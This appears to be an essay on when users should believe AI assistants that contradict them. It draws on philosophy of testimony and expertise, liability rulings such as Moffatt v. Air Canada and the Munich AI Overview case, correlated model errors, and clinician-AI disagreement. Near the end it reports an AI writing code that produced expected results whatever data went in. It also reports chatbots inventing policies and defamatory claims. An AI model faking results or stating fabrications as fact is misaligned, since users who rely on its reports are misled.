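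Another commenter proposed a better test, which compares two hypothetical posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in arithmetic. The other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of abuses. If both turn out to be AI-generated, the number is as valuable as before, but the accounts are worthless. So whether a machine can testify matters a great deal when the user would have to take somebody's word for a claim, and less when she can check it herself.

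### Speaking for the company

Perhaps the company speaks through the chatbot, which several philosophers consider a proxy. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Löhr quotes, say that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions, such as ordering chocolate through Alexa. If you receive socks instead, Amazon still owes you the chocolate.

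Löhr thinks the proxy view fails for real conversation, and imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. The device says the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn the oven on at six. Amazon could not have predicted either mistake, and the device isn't defective, because the manual warned that it would need time to learn. So the owner has no complaint against Amazon, yet cannot describe what happened without words like "told" and "promised", which imply that somebody owed something. Löhr thinks that either chatbots do not speak at all or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and prefers the second option.

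The example depends heavily on the manual. Most of the assistants that people argue with today use a model that does not retrain itself during a conversation, and the company decides what instructions and search tools it has. When ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro, OpenAI could fix the problem within hours, and apparently did. Broadening the idea of responsibility would also do little for users, who could then blame the chatbot but still get nothing from it.

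The proxy view works best when the company is the authority on the subject. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy. Users could challenge the bot's claim by going to someone who knew the policy. But nobody at OpenAI knows whether Sam's pool is open on the public holiday, so if the company is the speaker there, it has no more grounds for the claim than its product had.

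### Giving reasons on demand

Many philosophers think that chatbots make assertions, or something close enough. Almotahari (2025) disagrees, but sets out their best reply in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. They can grant that a language model has no beliefs or intentions and call what it does "quasi-assertion", as long as listeners get information from it in fundamentally the same way as they do from a person's assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give the example of an airport loudspeaker. They ask why an announcement should count as an assertion when an employee reads it out but not when a computer does.

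Almotahari answers that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker respects the listener by giving proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out, and anyone shown this respect in a joint activity owes it in return. We owe present language models no such respect, so they are not showing us any. They are therefore not cooperating and cannot assert. The argument appears valid, but Almotahari allows that this sense of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology. People can also get information they need from a source that doesn't respect them, as when a passenger learns her gate from a loudspeaker.

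The loudspeaker example does not prove Freiman and Miller's point either, because the airport is responsible for both announcements. A passenger who misses her flight because of one can complain at the same desk whichever voice she heard. The example shows that a machine can deliver a message for which someone else is responsible.

A burden of proof requires less than either side assumes. In a conversation, the penalty for failing to meet it falls on the claim, so the penalty applies whether or not the claimant minds. Sam could disregard the unsupported answer about the pool without settling whether his assistant had asserted anything. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, also quoted by Löhr, deny that two earlier chatbots were good candidates for making assertions because, they argue, losing credibility was not bad for them. That is a reason to expect less care from a chatbot than from a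 person who dreads looking foolish, but it doesn't excuse the chatbot's claims from needing support.

The duty in conversation is therefore to give reasons when asked or else withdraw the claim. An assistant can do this, as Nadia's did when it cited the council's summary and later opened the full rules. We can leave open whether it "owes" her the reasons in Brandom's full sense. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends a similar approach to the whole theory of knowledge as it applies to AI. Bell says we should treat an AI system as if it were a human witness when that helps to answer a particular question, without claiming that it literally testifies, and notice where the comparison fails.

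Bare assurances are one place where the comparison between people and AI fails. If a neighbour says "I'm certain, I've swum there every holiday for years", her word is some evidence, partly because she would be embarrassed to be wrong. An assistant's "I'm certain" has no such backing, so its claim has to rest entirely on the reasons it gives. Those reasons also have to lead to something outside its own text, because a language model can produce reasons as fluently as answers. Gemini 3, for example, gave Karpathy many reasons when it told him that his genuine articles were fakes.

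### Who bears the consequences

Companies have used their contracts to make users bear the consequences of AI errors. In the opinion article *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj reports that OpenAI's 2023 terms made users solely responsible for what its systems produce. In its December 2024 terms, the company told users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it. Bhardwaj objects that unless the law intervenes, "the entire burden of discerning truth from falsehood falls on the reader".

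Terms of service that require users to check an assistant's answers may decide who bears a loss, but they are not evidence that an answer is true. If an assistant tells Sam that the pool is closed and gives no source, his agreement to check the answer does not make it any better supported. The terms also bind only people who have accepted them, not others the assistant makes false statements about.

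Air Canada tried to shift responsibility for a wrong answer onto its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, applied in time and was refused. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

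Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had misled a customer who reasonably relied on it. The link did not help, because the airline could not explain why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had the burden of persuasion, on the balance of probabilities, but the airline lost two points by producing no evidence. It relied on the terms of its tariff without submitting them. It also denied Moffatt's figure of about $380 for each discounted flight without offering another, though nobody was better placed to know its fares, and Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different fare. He awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (His sums contain two slips. The amounts he lists give damages of $670.88,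 so Moffatt seems to have lost $20 to arithmetic.)

The reasoning suits a company's chatbot talking about the company's own prices. It is harder to apply to a general assistant that misstates an airline's fares, because the assistant's provider has no fare page of its own that the answer could contradict.

The injured parties in a German case were a Munich publisher and its subsidiary rather than customers. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the publisher's online shop. The search produced an AI Overview, the generated summary shown with search results, which began with "Yes", said that the business was known for dubious practices, and connected it with firms accused of luring customers into subscriptions. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention either company. When the companies went to court and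 denied any connection with those firms, Google replied that it had to dispute the denial because it did not know whether it was true. The companies therefore had to disprove an accusation for which Google had offered no evidence. They did so with a sworn statement, and Google offered nothing substantial to counter it.

On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court, held Google directly liable. The court reasoned that the overview was Google's own content because it had its own wording and headings and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the text with those pages. The publishers could not have sued the websites instead, because the websites had never made the accusation.

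Google's lawyers also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but ruled that it was no defence. German courts already hold publishers liable for a self-contained headline, even if readers could have learned the truth from the article. An overview likewise gives a complete answer with no hint that it may be unreliable, so users have no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

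The judgment bears on the philosophers' dispute in two ways. The judges considered whether Google's duty to examine an overview might begin only when someone objects, which is how a burden of proof works in conversation. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had objected by email and through Google's online form. They also gave the opinions in the overview less free-speech protection than usual, partly because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's conviction. The court therefore held Google responsible for a statement without supposing that anybody at Google believed it. A legal system can evidently assign responsibility for what an AI system produces before anyone has settled whether the system is speaking.

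The ruling is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying that its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, the point on which it had lost. Google announced an appeal on 12 June, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), and there seems to be no published decision on it yet. Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different approach in another AI case. The law firm SKW Schwarz nevertheless finds a common principle in the two decisions, that a provider is liable when people would understand the output as its own statement. In the United States, Google failed in July to get activist Robby Starbuck's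 suit over false AI statements dismissed, which means only that the case can continue, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

None of this directly helps users who believed a wrong answer from a general assistant. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, may help some of them. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But if the company fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume the defect. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure,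 she need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court must then presume whichever she has shown to be likely, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

These rules move part of the burden of proof to the party with access to the product's inner workings, but only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It would not cover Moffatt's air fare or a month's rent. According to its preamble, information is not itself a product. Someone injured by taking a dangerous dose of a medicine on an assistant's advice would therefore have suffered a covered harm, but would still have to persuade a court that the false answer was a defect in the software and not merely bad information.

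## When a non-expert should defer, and when not

The user first has to decide whether to believe the AI's answer, no matter who would bear the consequences if it were wrong. Suppose Omar thinks his boiler keeps losing pressure because a radiator valve leaks, and an assistant tells him that the expansion vessel has failed. Omar lacks the training to judge this himself, but he may still have good reason to defer, which means adopting the assistant's view because it is better placed to know. He has to work out whether he has such a reason without becoming a heating engineer.

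### How a novice can judge an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the problem its modern form. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice with no time to learn the subject must decide which to trust. Some philosophers hold that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a stronger reason not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two speakers conflict, since the novice can't believe both. He adds that facts about a speaker can remove the entitlement. In his example, you are in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear someone describing the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Barrett was in much the same position when ChatGPT told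 him that nobody had invaded Venezuela, but he had no easy way to tell that it lacked the information to say so.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Unlike Goldman's novice, a user in a dispute has an opinion of her own that she is willing to rely on, so she has to compare the assistant's reliability with her own as well as with other people's.

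Arguments are of limited help to a novice because she usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies can mislead, since a well-coached witness has them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. An AI assistant always has a reply, so having one is almost no evidence that it is right. Gemini 3, for example, had an answer to every article Karpathy showed it. The useful part of an assistant's argument is whatever the user can inspect for herself, as Nadia could read the appeal rules without being a lawyer.

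Agreement among experts looks like better evidence, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. A guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes, so they add no support to the guru's opinion. Let H be the claim, and suppose expert X already believes it. A second expert Y who also believes H gives the novice extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

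The two sides are equal when Y agrees with X equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's opinion then adds no evidence, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to fail when the novice is unsure how reliable X is and Y chose to follow X after seeing X proved right many times, because Y's loyalty is then some evidence about X. The inequality still gives the right test once the novice knows how reliable X is.

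Users can get a second opinion by pasting their question into another assistant, as Labenz did with his son's treatment plan, but assistants tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so a better model will not necessarily give a better second opinion.

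Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The paper concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one. Some correlation is unavoidable for people and models alike, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who reasonably called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. That doesn't explain why the models' figure is so much higher.

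An example with invented numbers shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that two assistants each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a matching answer from the second would raise the chance that the first is right from 90% to 99.6%. Now suppose instead that the second also fails on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 87% of those cases. A matching answer then raises the chance only to about 94%, while a different answer lowers it to about 46%. A user who consults a second assistant should therefore give more weight to disagreement than to agreement.

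An assistant's credential would be a good score on a test written by experts in the subject. The 90.5% score on Colombian law is useful to a tenant in Bogotá if she uses the same model in the same configuration, but it is not evidence that the assistant has the right information about the lease she signed.

Goldman illustrates bias with research on cancer drugs, where 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assistant gains nothing by telling Sam that the pool is closed. But its provider has a commercial interest in what the assistant says about the provider's products and in whether users come back, and a user can seldom tell how these interests affect a given answer.

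Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice can assess them because a question that is beyond her at one time can be easy at another. Few people today can say whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A driver who can't diagnose her car can see that it runs after the mechanic's repair. Regular users have plenty of this evidence about assistants, such as whether a train left from the platform the assistant gave or a stain came out with the method it suggested. But the record covers only answers that later became easy to check, which are probably not the hardest ones, and it may belong to a model that the company has since replaced. It also doesn't transfer well between subjects, so a hundred good recipes give Omar little reason to trust an assistant about boilers.

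Levy doubts that any of Goldman's criteria can help a person who has no idea whom to believe. In his view, they only extend the trust she already has to new people and claims. Someone who trusts cranks will ask cranks to appraise the experts, and judging whether a consensus formed independently takes expertise. His main example is the public argument over climate change, where most people will never see anything that settles the matter for them. Everyday disputes often end in something the user can see, such as a lease or a working boiler, which gives her an initial record of who was right. Levy's pessimism is more convincing for questions like how to treat a rare cancer, where a lay user may never find out whether another plan would have worked better.

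### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Even if the record shows that the assistant is more reliable than the user on a certain kind of question, it is unclear what she should do with her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds the preemption view, that an authority's belief should replace those reasons. On this view, if the user conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself, the authority's belief becomes her reason, and she no longer weighs her other reasons against it.

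Zagzebski adapts an argument that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made about buying and selling shares. If your adviser picks shares better than you do, then overruling the adviser whenever you feel strongly will make your results worse overall. Compromise doesn't help either. Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, which is critical of preemption, illustrates the reasoning with an authority who gives a claim a probability of 0.78. If I think the claim is false and give my doubts some weight, I end up below 0.78, although by assumption the authority was more likely than I was to have the right figure.

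Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not this argument for it, objects that an investor must either sell or not, but a believer can also suspend judgement. If she did so in some of the cases where she and the expert differ, she would give up some truths but avoid some errors. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that the believer will do best by following the authority in that as well. Her reply works for a good doctor, who says when the tests are inconclusive, but less well for an assistant that answers everything, as the chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 test did. The user of such an assistant may have to suspend judgement herself.

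On the rival total-evidence view, an authority's word is a weighty reason that adds to the believer's other reasons instead of replacing them. Trent Dougherty, who defends this view, doubts that people can preempt their own reasons at all, since they would have to keep those reasons without being influenced by them. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption gives especially bad results when the believer and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. A student who understands a proof would have to believe the theorem because her professor does, and no longer because of the proof. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) discusses the tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing the authority without weighing evidence.

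The track-record argument is sound if the authority is more reliable by about the same margin on every question, or if the non-expert can't tell where the margin shrinks. This may well be true of an investor's hunches. But if she works for one of the companies and knows that its factory has burned down, she should overrule an adviser who hasn't heard. A user is often in the same position when they know something specific that the assistant doesn't.

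### Artificial authorities

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be an authority in this sense. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice, which a system without beliefs can't do. Rico Hauswald argues that we should change this view because people relate to language models much as they relate to human authorities. As Mizrahi (2025) reports in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald holds that users defer to a model when they treat its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough for them to adopt the beliefs those outputs suggest. On this account, the outputs are suitable for deference if they are reliably related to the truth.

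Mizrahi makes two arguments against Hauswald. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense of producing talk without regard for its truth, and deserve no epistemic respect. The second is that they can't take responsibility for their outputs. The first argument needs the further premise that nothing indifferent to truth can be reliable, and a thermometer is a counterexample. Hauswald seems to have had something similar in mind, since he asks in the title of his reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The second argument gives users a reason to worry about who will compensate them for errors, but a source that can't take responsibility may still be right more often than they are.

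Others have tried to separate expertise from authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high accuracy can neither give an AI system genuine expertise nor oblige people to rely on it. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to another critic that an AI system needn't be an expert to be a source of epistemic authority. Zagzebski had already accepted that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver, but added that authority between people is stronger because it also involves trust. The weaker kind of authority is enough for Omar, who only wants to know why his boiler loses pressure.

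Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption even for AI systems that qualify as authorities, because it has users replace their own reasons with the system's verdict. If a system is usually right, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. The system also doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, which can reveal a human expert's mistake. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a user who has dropped her own is left with none. (This last problem is less serious with a chat assistant, which will give reasons at any length, good or bad.) Lange says that people should instead defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances.

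- The question lies outside the domain in which people have tested the system. Probably nobody has tested Sam's assistant on the holiday hours of swimming pools in his town.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. Coleman had this about Copilot once it had dismissed several good sources on the same event.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, whether human or artificial. For Nadia, this was the clerk at the council office.
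- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Marta's memory of signing a lease seemed to be one.

Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but the rule is quite close to preemption with exceptions, because a user who finds none of the four circumstances defers. The rule also doesn't settle whom to believe once she stops deferring. Nadia's clerk and Marta were both wrong. The four circumstances are better read as reasons to look further before deciding. A user can sometimes remove the fourth by telling the assistant what she knows and asking again, as Lange suggests.

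Few current systems qualify as authorities by Lange's standard. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when one of the four circumstances arises. Medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials come close. The standard is sensible for a cancer scan but too strict for most everyday questions. A general assistant would not count as an authority on the capital of Australia, yet someone who vaguely remembers that it is Sydney should accept the assistant's answer of Canberra. For her to defer, the assistant only has to be more reliable than she is on that sort of question.

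### The arithmetic of a disagreement

For questions with two possible answers, we can work out how much more reliable it has to be. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy on questions of a certain kind and *u* the user's accuracy on the same questions, and suppose that their errors are independent. They disagree when the assistant is right and the user wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *u*), or when the user is right and the assistant wrong, which has probability *u*(1 − *a*). So

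P(assistant right | they disagree) = *a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)].

If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the user 60%, then when exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the assistant is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.03), or about 0.93. On the user's own affairs, the assistant may be guessing, with an accuracy of 50%, while the user is right 98% of the time. The probability then falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.49), or 0.02. These accuracies are illustrative, but whoever is more accurate on that kind of question is always more likely to be right.

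| Dispute | Assistant's accuracy | User's accuracy | Chance the assistant is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge that the user half remembers | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The same, but the user objects only when she has a definite reason | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Marta's notice period, her memory against the agency's standard agreement | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Whether the user took her tablet this morning | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

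The second row matters because users usually accept an answer when they have no idea, and mostly dispute it when they think they know better. A user's accuracy in the disputes she starts may therefore be well above her average for the subject, though it may not be if she feels certain about most things.

The formula can also be used to compare preemption with total evidence. Under both views, the user in the first row should accept the assistant's answer. Preemption, which ignores her own contrary opinion, would leave her 95% confident in it, and total evidence would leave her 93% confident, a difference that will hardly ever change what she does. The choice between the views matters when her accuracy varies from question to question and she can tell when it is high. She should then use a different value of *u* for the question about her tablet than for the one about Australia, and it would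 be a mistake to apply preemption to every question.

Users' and assistants' errors are often not independent, because both can pick up the same popular misconceptions. If they were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of questions in the first row. If both are wrong on 4% instead, the assistant is right in about 97% of their disagreements, because the user shares most of its mistakes and so doesn't dispute them. But their agreement is then poor evidence, because the answers they agree on are right only about 94% of the time, slightly below the assistant's overall accuracy of 95%. If they were never wrong on the same question, the assistant would be right in 89% of disagreements.

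Many questions have more than two possible answers, so both sides of a dispute can be wrong. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree about the year a local bridge opened. The assistant gets such dates right 60% of the time and the user 30%, and when both are wrong they name different years in 80% of cases. When they disagree, there is about a 55% chance that the assistant is right, a 16% chance that the user is right, and a 29% chance that neither is. Showing that the user is wrong raises the assistant's chance of being right only to about 65%. This is another reason for each side to bear the burden of persuasion for its own answer, as Nadia and her assistant did for their two days.

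Most users couldn't put numbers on *a* and *u* for a real dispute, but they can often tell which is larger. That is enough to decide whom to believe if they have to choose without checking. Whether they should act on the answer also depends on how bad it would be to act on a wrong answer or ignore a right one.

### Having access and sounding certain

The assistant does so badly on the user's own affairs mainly because it can't observe them. The sociologist John Heritage, who studies conversation, distinguishes a speaker's epistemic status from their epistemic stance. Status is how well placed a speaker is to know something compared with the other person, and stance is how knowledgeable their wording makes them appear. The two usually match, but they can differ. If a nurse says "You still have the headache", the patient hears a question despite the wording, because both know that only the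 patient can feel the headache.

A user who says "I think I only took one tablet" is a better source than an assistant that replies "You have taken the standard dose of two," even though she sounds less certain. She was there, and the assistant has only the leaflet to go on. Assistants state guesses and facts with the same confidence, so users should ask what the assistant's claim is based on rather than how certain it sounds. If it is based only on what usually happens, they should normally trust their own observation.

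Popowicz makes a similar point about human authorities. Someone who asks the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles has almost no relevant evidence of his own, since he can learn little about quarks from how cricket balls behave. When the same person consults a doctor, he has first-hand evidence of his symptoms, which the doctor lacks and needs. He also knows what he wants from treatment, such as whether he would accept a shorter life for a better one. Preemption therefore suits the conversation with Higgs much better than the one with the doctor.

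For the same reason, users are usually the better source on what they own and what is happening around them. If Sam is standing outside the pool and the doors are locked, the usual opening hours don't give an assistant a good reason to contradict him. Contradicting a person about her own symptoms not only risks error but can also be unjust to her.

The user's advantage in observing something does not extend to interpreting it. Priya knows better than any assistant that her left arm has been numb since breakfast. But when she adds that it is only because she slept on it, she is making a claim about the cause, and feeling the numbness gives her no special access to that. The assistant may have been trained on a lot of writing about numb arms and be right to object. Likewise, Sam can see that the doors are locked but not whether the pool has closed for lunch or for good. Such disputes often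 contain two questions with different values of *a* and *u*, so it may be sensible for the assistant to defer on one and the user on the other.

People don't always check the evidence they have access to. Marta had not opened the drawer. She was certain because she had signed a lease, but it was the wrong one, and the assistant had no way to tell. A user's claim deserves much more weight if she has just checked than if she only could, so it is fair for an assistant to ask whether she has.

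### When doctors disagree with machines

The fullest debate about disagreeing with an AI system concerns physicians and began with proposals to use diagnostic software for second opinions. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, like the software's speed and breadth. But they worry that it can't share responsibility for a diagnosis, as a physician giving a second opinion normally does, and that it may not be able to explain its conclusion. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician may proceed if the software confirms her diagnosis but should get another physician's opinion to break the tie if it contradicts her.

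Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. A physician and the software can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and if she can't see the software's reasons, she can't tell whether it has confirmed her diagnosis. So if disagreement calls for another human opinion, agreement should as well. But then every patient would need another physician and the software would save no time, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

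Whether agreement deserves as much suspicion as disagreement depends on how far the errors overlap. Suppose a physician gets a yes/no diagnosis right for 85 patients in 100 and the software for 90. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 22 patients and agree on a wrong diagnosis for only one or two. A hospital with few physicians to spare should then follow Kempt and Nagel and use them on the disagreements. If instead both are wrong about the same 8 patients, perhaps because the software learned from physicians' own labels, they disagree about only 9 patients. Under the same rule, 8 others go home with a wrong diagnosis that nobody questions. Jongsma and Sand's warning is important in the second hospital, but following it in the first would take too much of the physicians' time. Their point about different reasons also seems partly mistaken. By Goldman's test, agreement is worth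 something because the two reached the same answer by separate routes, as long as both routes are any good.

Some conflicts with a machine are mistakes or malfunctions rather than real disagreements. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, describe three patients whom a physician and a diagnostic system assess for breast cancer. In the first case, the physician makes a mistake by copying down the wrong treatment history. In the second, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman who has no complaints. Only the third case is a disagreement in the full sense, because the system finds early cancer where the physician finds none, and she can see how it might have reached that result. Kempt and colleagues worry that if physicians treat every conflict as a disagreement, the burden of proof will shift towards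 them, and they will have to defend their expertise against a system that may only have misread an image. They add that this could discourage physicians from proposing rare diagnoses.

Jongsma and Sand, now writing with Pozzi, are more sceptical about general rules in their latest paper, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). They argue that it is not enough for clinicians to defer to the system, overrule it or call in another human. Clinicians should first work out what type of disagreement they have and what role the AI plays in the decision. They also think that some disagreements are valuable, because medical decisions are uncertain and a conflict can reveal that uncertainty.

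Much of this also applies to lay users, starting with the difference between mistakes, malfunctions and real disagreements. Marta made a mistake, and ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture was a malfunction. Nadia's case was closer to a real disagreement while she had a clerk's word against a summary on a website. In the first two cases, someone only had to find the error, not weigh one opinion against another.

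The rule of disagreement is harder to transfer to lay users because it assumes that the two opinions deserve roughly equal weight. A physician and a good diagnostic system may be nearly equal, but a lay user and an assistant seldom are. The assistant probably knows far more than the user about a drug interaction, but far less about what she swallowed this morning. In either case, one side is more likely to be right, even without a third opinion. A user also has no colleague nearby, and finding someone to ask may take more effort than the question is worth. So she has most reason to consult another person when she and the assistant are about equally likely to be right, or when acting on the wrong answer would be very bad, as it might be with a drug interaction.

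A user who is deciding only for herself, and is willing to bear any loss, can accept weaker evidence than a physician, who has to justify her decision to a patient. The user needs stronger evidence when the answer affects other people, as with the letter that would have accused Dana's courier of theft.

Kempt and Nagel also see a risk in the order in which opinions are given. If the software reports first, a physician can work backwards from its diagnosis to a matching one of her own, and their agreement is then very little evidence that the diagnosis is right. When a lay user consults an assistant, either one's opinion can influence the other's. A user who reads the answer before trying to remember may come to remember it that way, and one who opens with "It's one month's notice, isn't it?" gives the assistant an answer to repeat. Marta would have learned more by writing down what she remembered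 and then asking, without suggesting an answer, how to find her notice period. A good answer would have been to read the signed lease.

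## What checking costs, and who can do it more cheaply

Checking a claim has several parts, and users and assistants are good at different ones, so neither can always do it more easily. Marta could check her lease with less effort than her assistant could. Nadia's assistant opened the full appeal rules in seconds, whereas Nadia would first have had to find out that they existed.

### The parts of a check

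To check a claim, someone has to find a source, understand it, judge whether it supports the claim, and act on the result. Marta has to get her lease out of a drawer and read a clause of legal English. She then has to judge whether this is the lease on her present flat and whether a later letter changed it, and put a new date in her own letter.

It is easy to overlook the work of judging whether a source answers the question. Lena's assistant found a genuine price list, but it was for the wrong exhibition. Being able to act on the answer can matter more than all the earlier steps. A traveller who learns at the departure gate that she needs a visa has checked successfully, but too late for it to help.

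| Dispute | Finding a source | Understanding it | Judging whether it supports the claim | Acting on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled public fact | Assistant, by a few minutes | Either | Either | User, with little to do |
| Recent event | Assistant, if a reliable source exists yet | Either | Hard for both | User, who may do best to wait |
| User's own circumstances | User | Assistant, once the user shares the document | User, who knows what the document refers to | User |
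| Specialist question | Assistant | Assistant | Both together, or a professional | User, sometimes through a professional |
| Advice | Assistant, for the facts | Either | User, for how much each fact matters to her | User |

The assistant is better placed to find sources only if it actually searches, and the Tow Center pointed out that it doesn't always do so. Judging a specialist question often takes facts from both sides. An assistant can find the warning about taking a painkiller with a blood thinner faster than the user can, but she knows what is in her bathroom cabinet. So the easiest check is often one they do together. If Marta photographs her twenty-page lease, the assistant can find the notice clause while she confirms the address on the front. In every row, the user has to act on the result, though an assistant with access to her email or bookings can do some of this for her.

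### The checking that users already do

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at one American university. Nearly all of them regularly used AI tools they did not fully trust. Thirty-one said they checked answers against something other than a language model, and 32 repeatedly reworded their prompts to get usable answers. Viana and colleagues call this invisible labour, because a chatbot's logs don't record what its users look up afterwards.

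By their account, an assistant saves time only when prompting it, checking its answers and correcting them take less time in total than doing the task the old way. Twenty-two of the students had given up on using an assistant for at least one kind of task. One stopped using it to find research papers because it kept inventing them, and picking out the real ones took at least as long as searching for papers directly.

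Another student, who analyses data in the programming language R, spent two hours prompting an AI without success, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. Soon afterwards, the student noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, and found that the AI had written a function that generated the expected results. By then the student had delegated so much code that they had forgotten how to set up a basic data table. Users need such skills to understand and judge an AI's work, so those who delegate heavily may find each later check harder.

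We can't estimate from the interviews how much time checking takes in general, because the students volunteered, two-thirds of them were in science and engineering, and some may have wanted to seem careful. According to *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), Mozannar and colleagues found that 21 programmers using the coding assistant Copilot spent an average of 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying its suggestions, based on the programmers' own later annotations.

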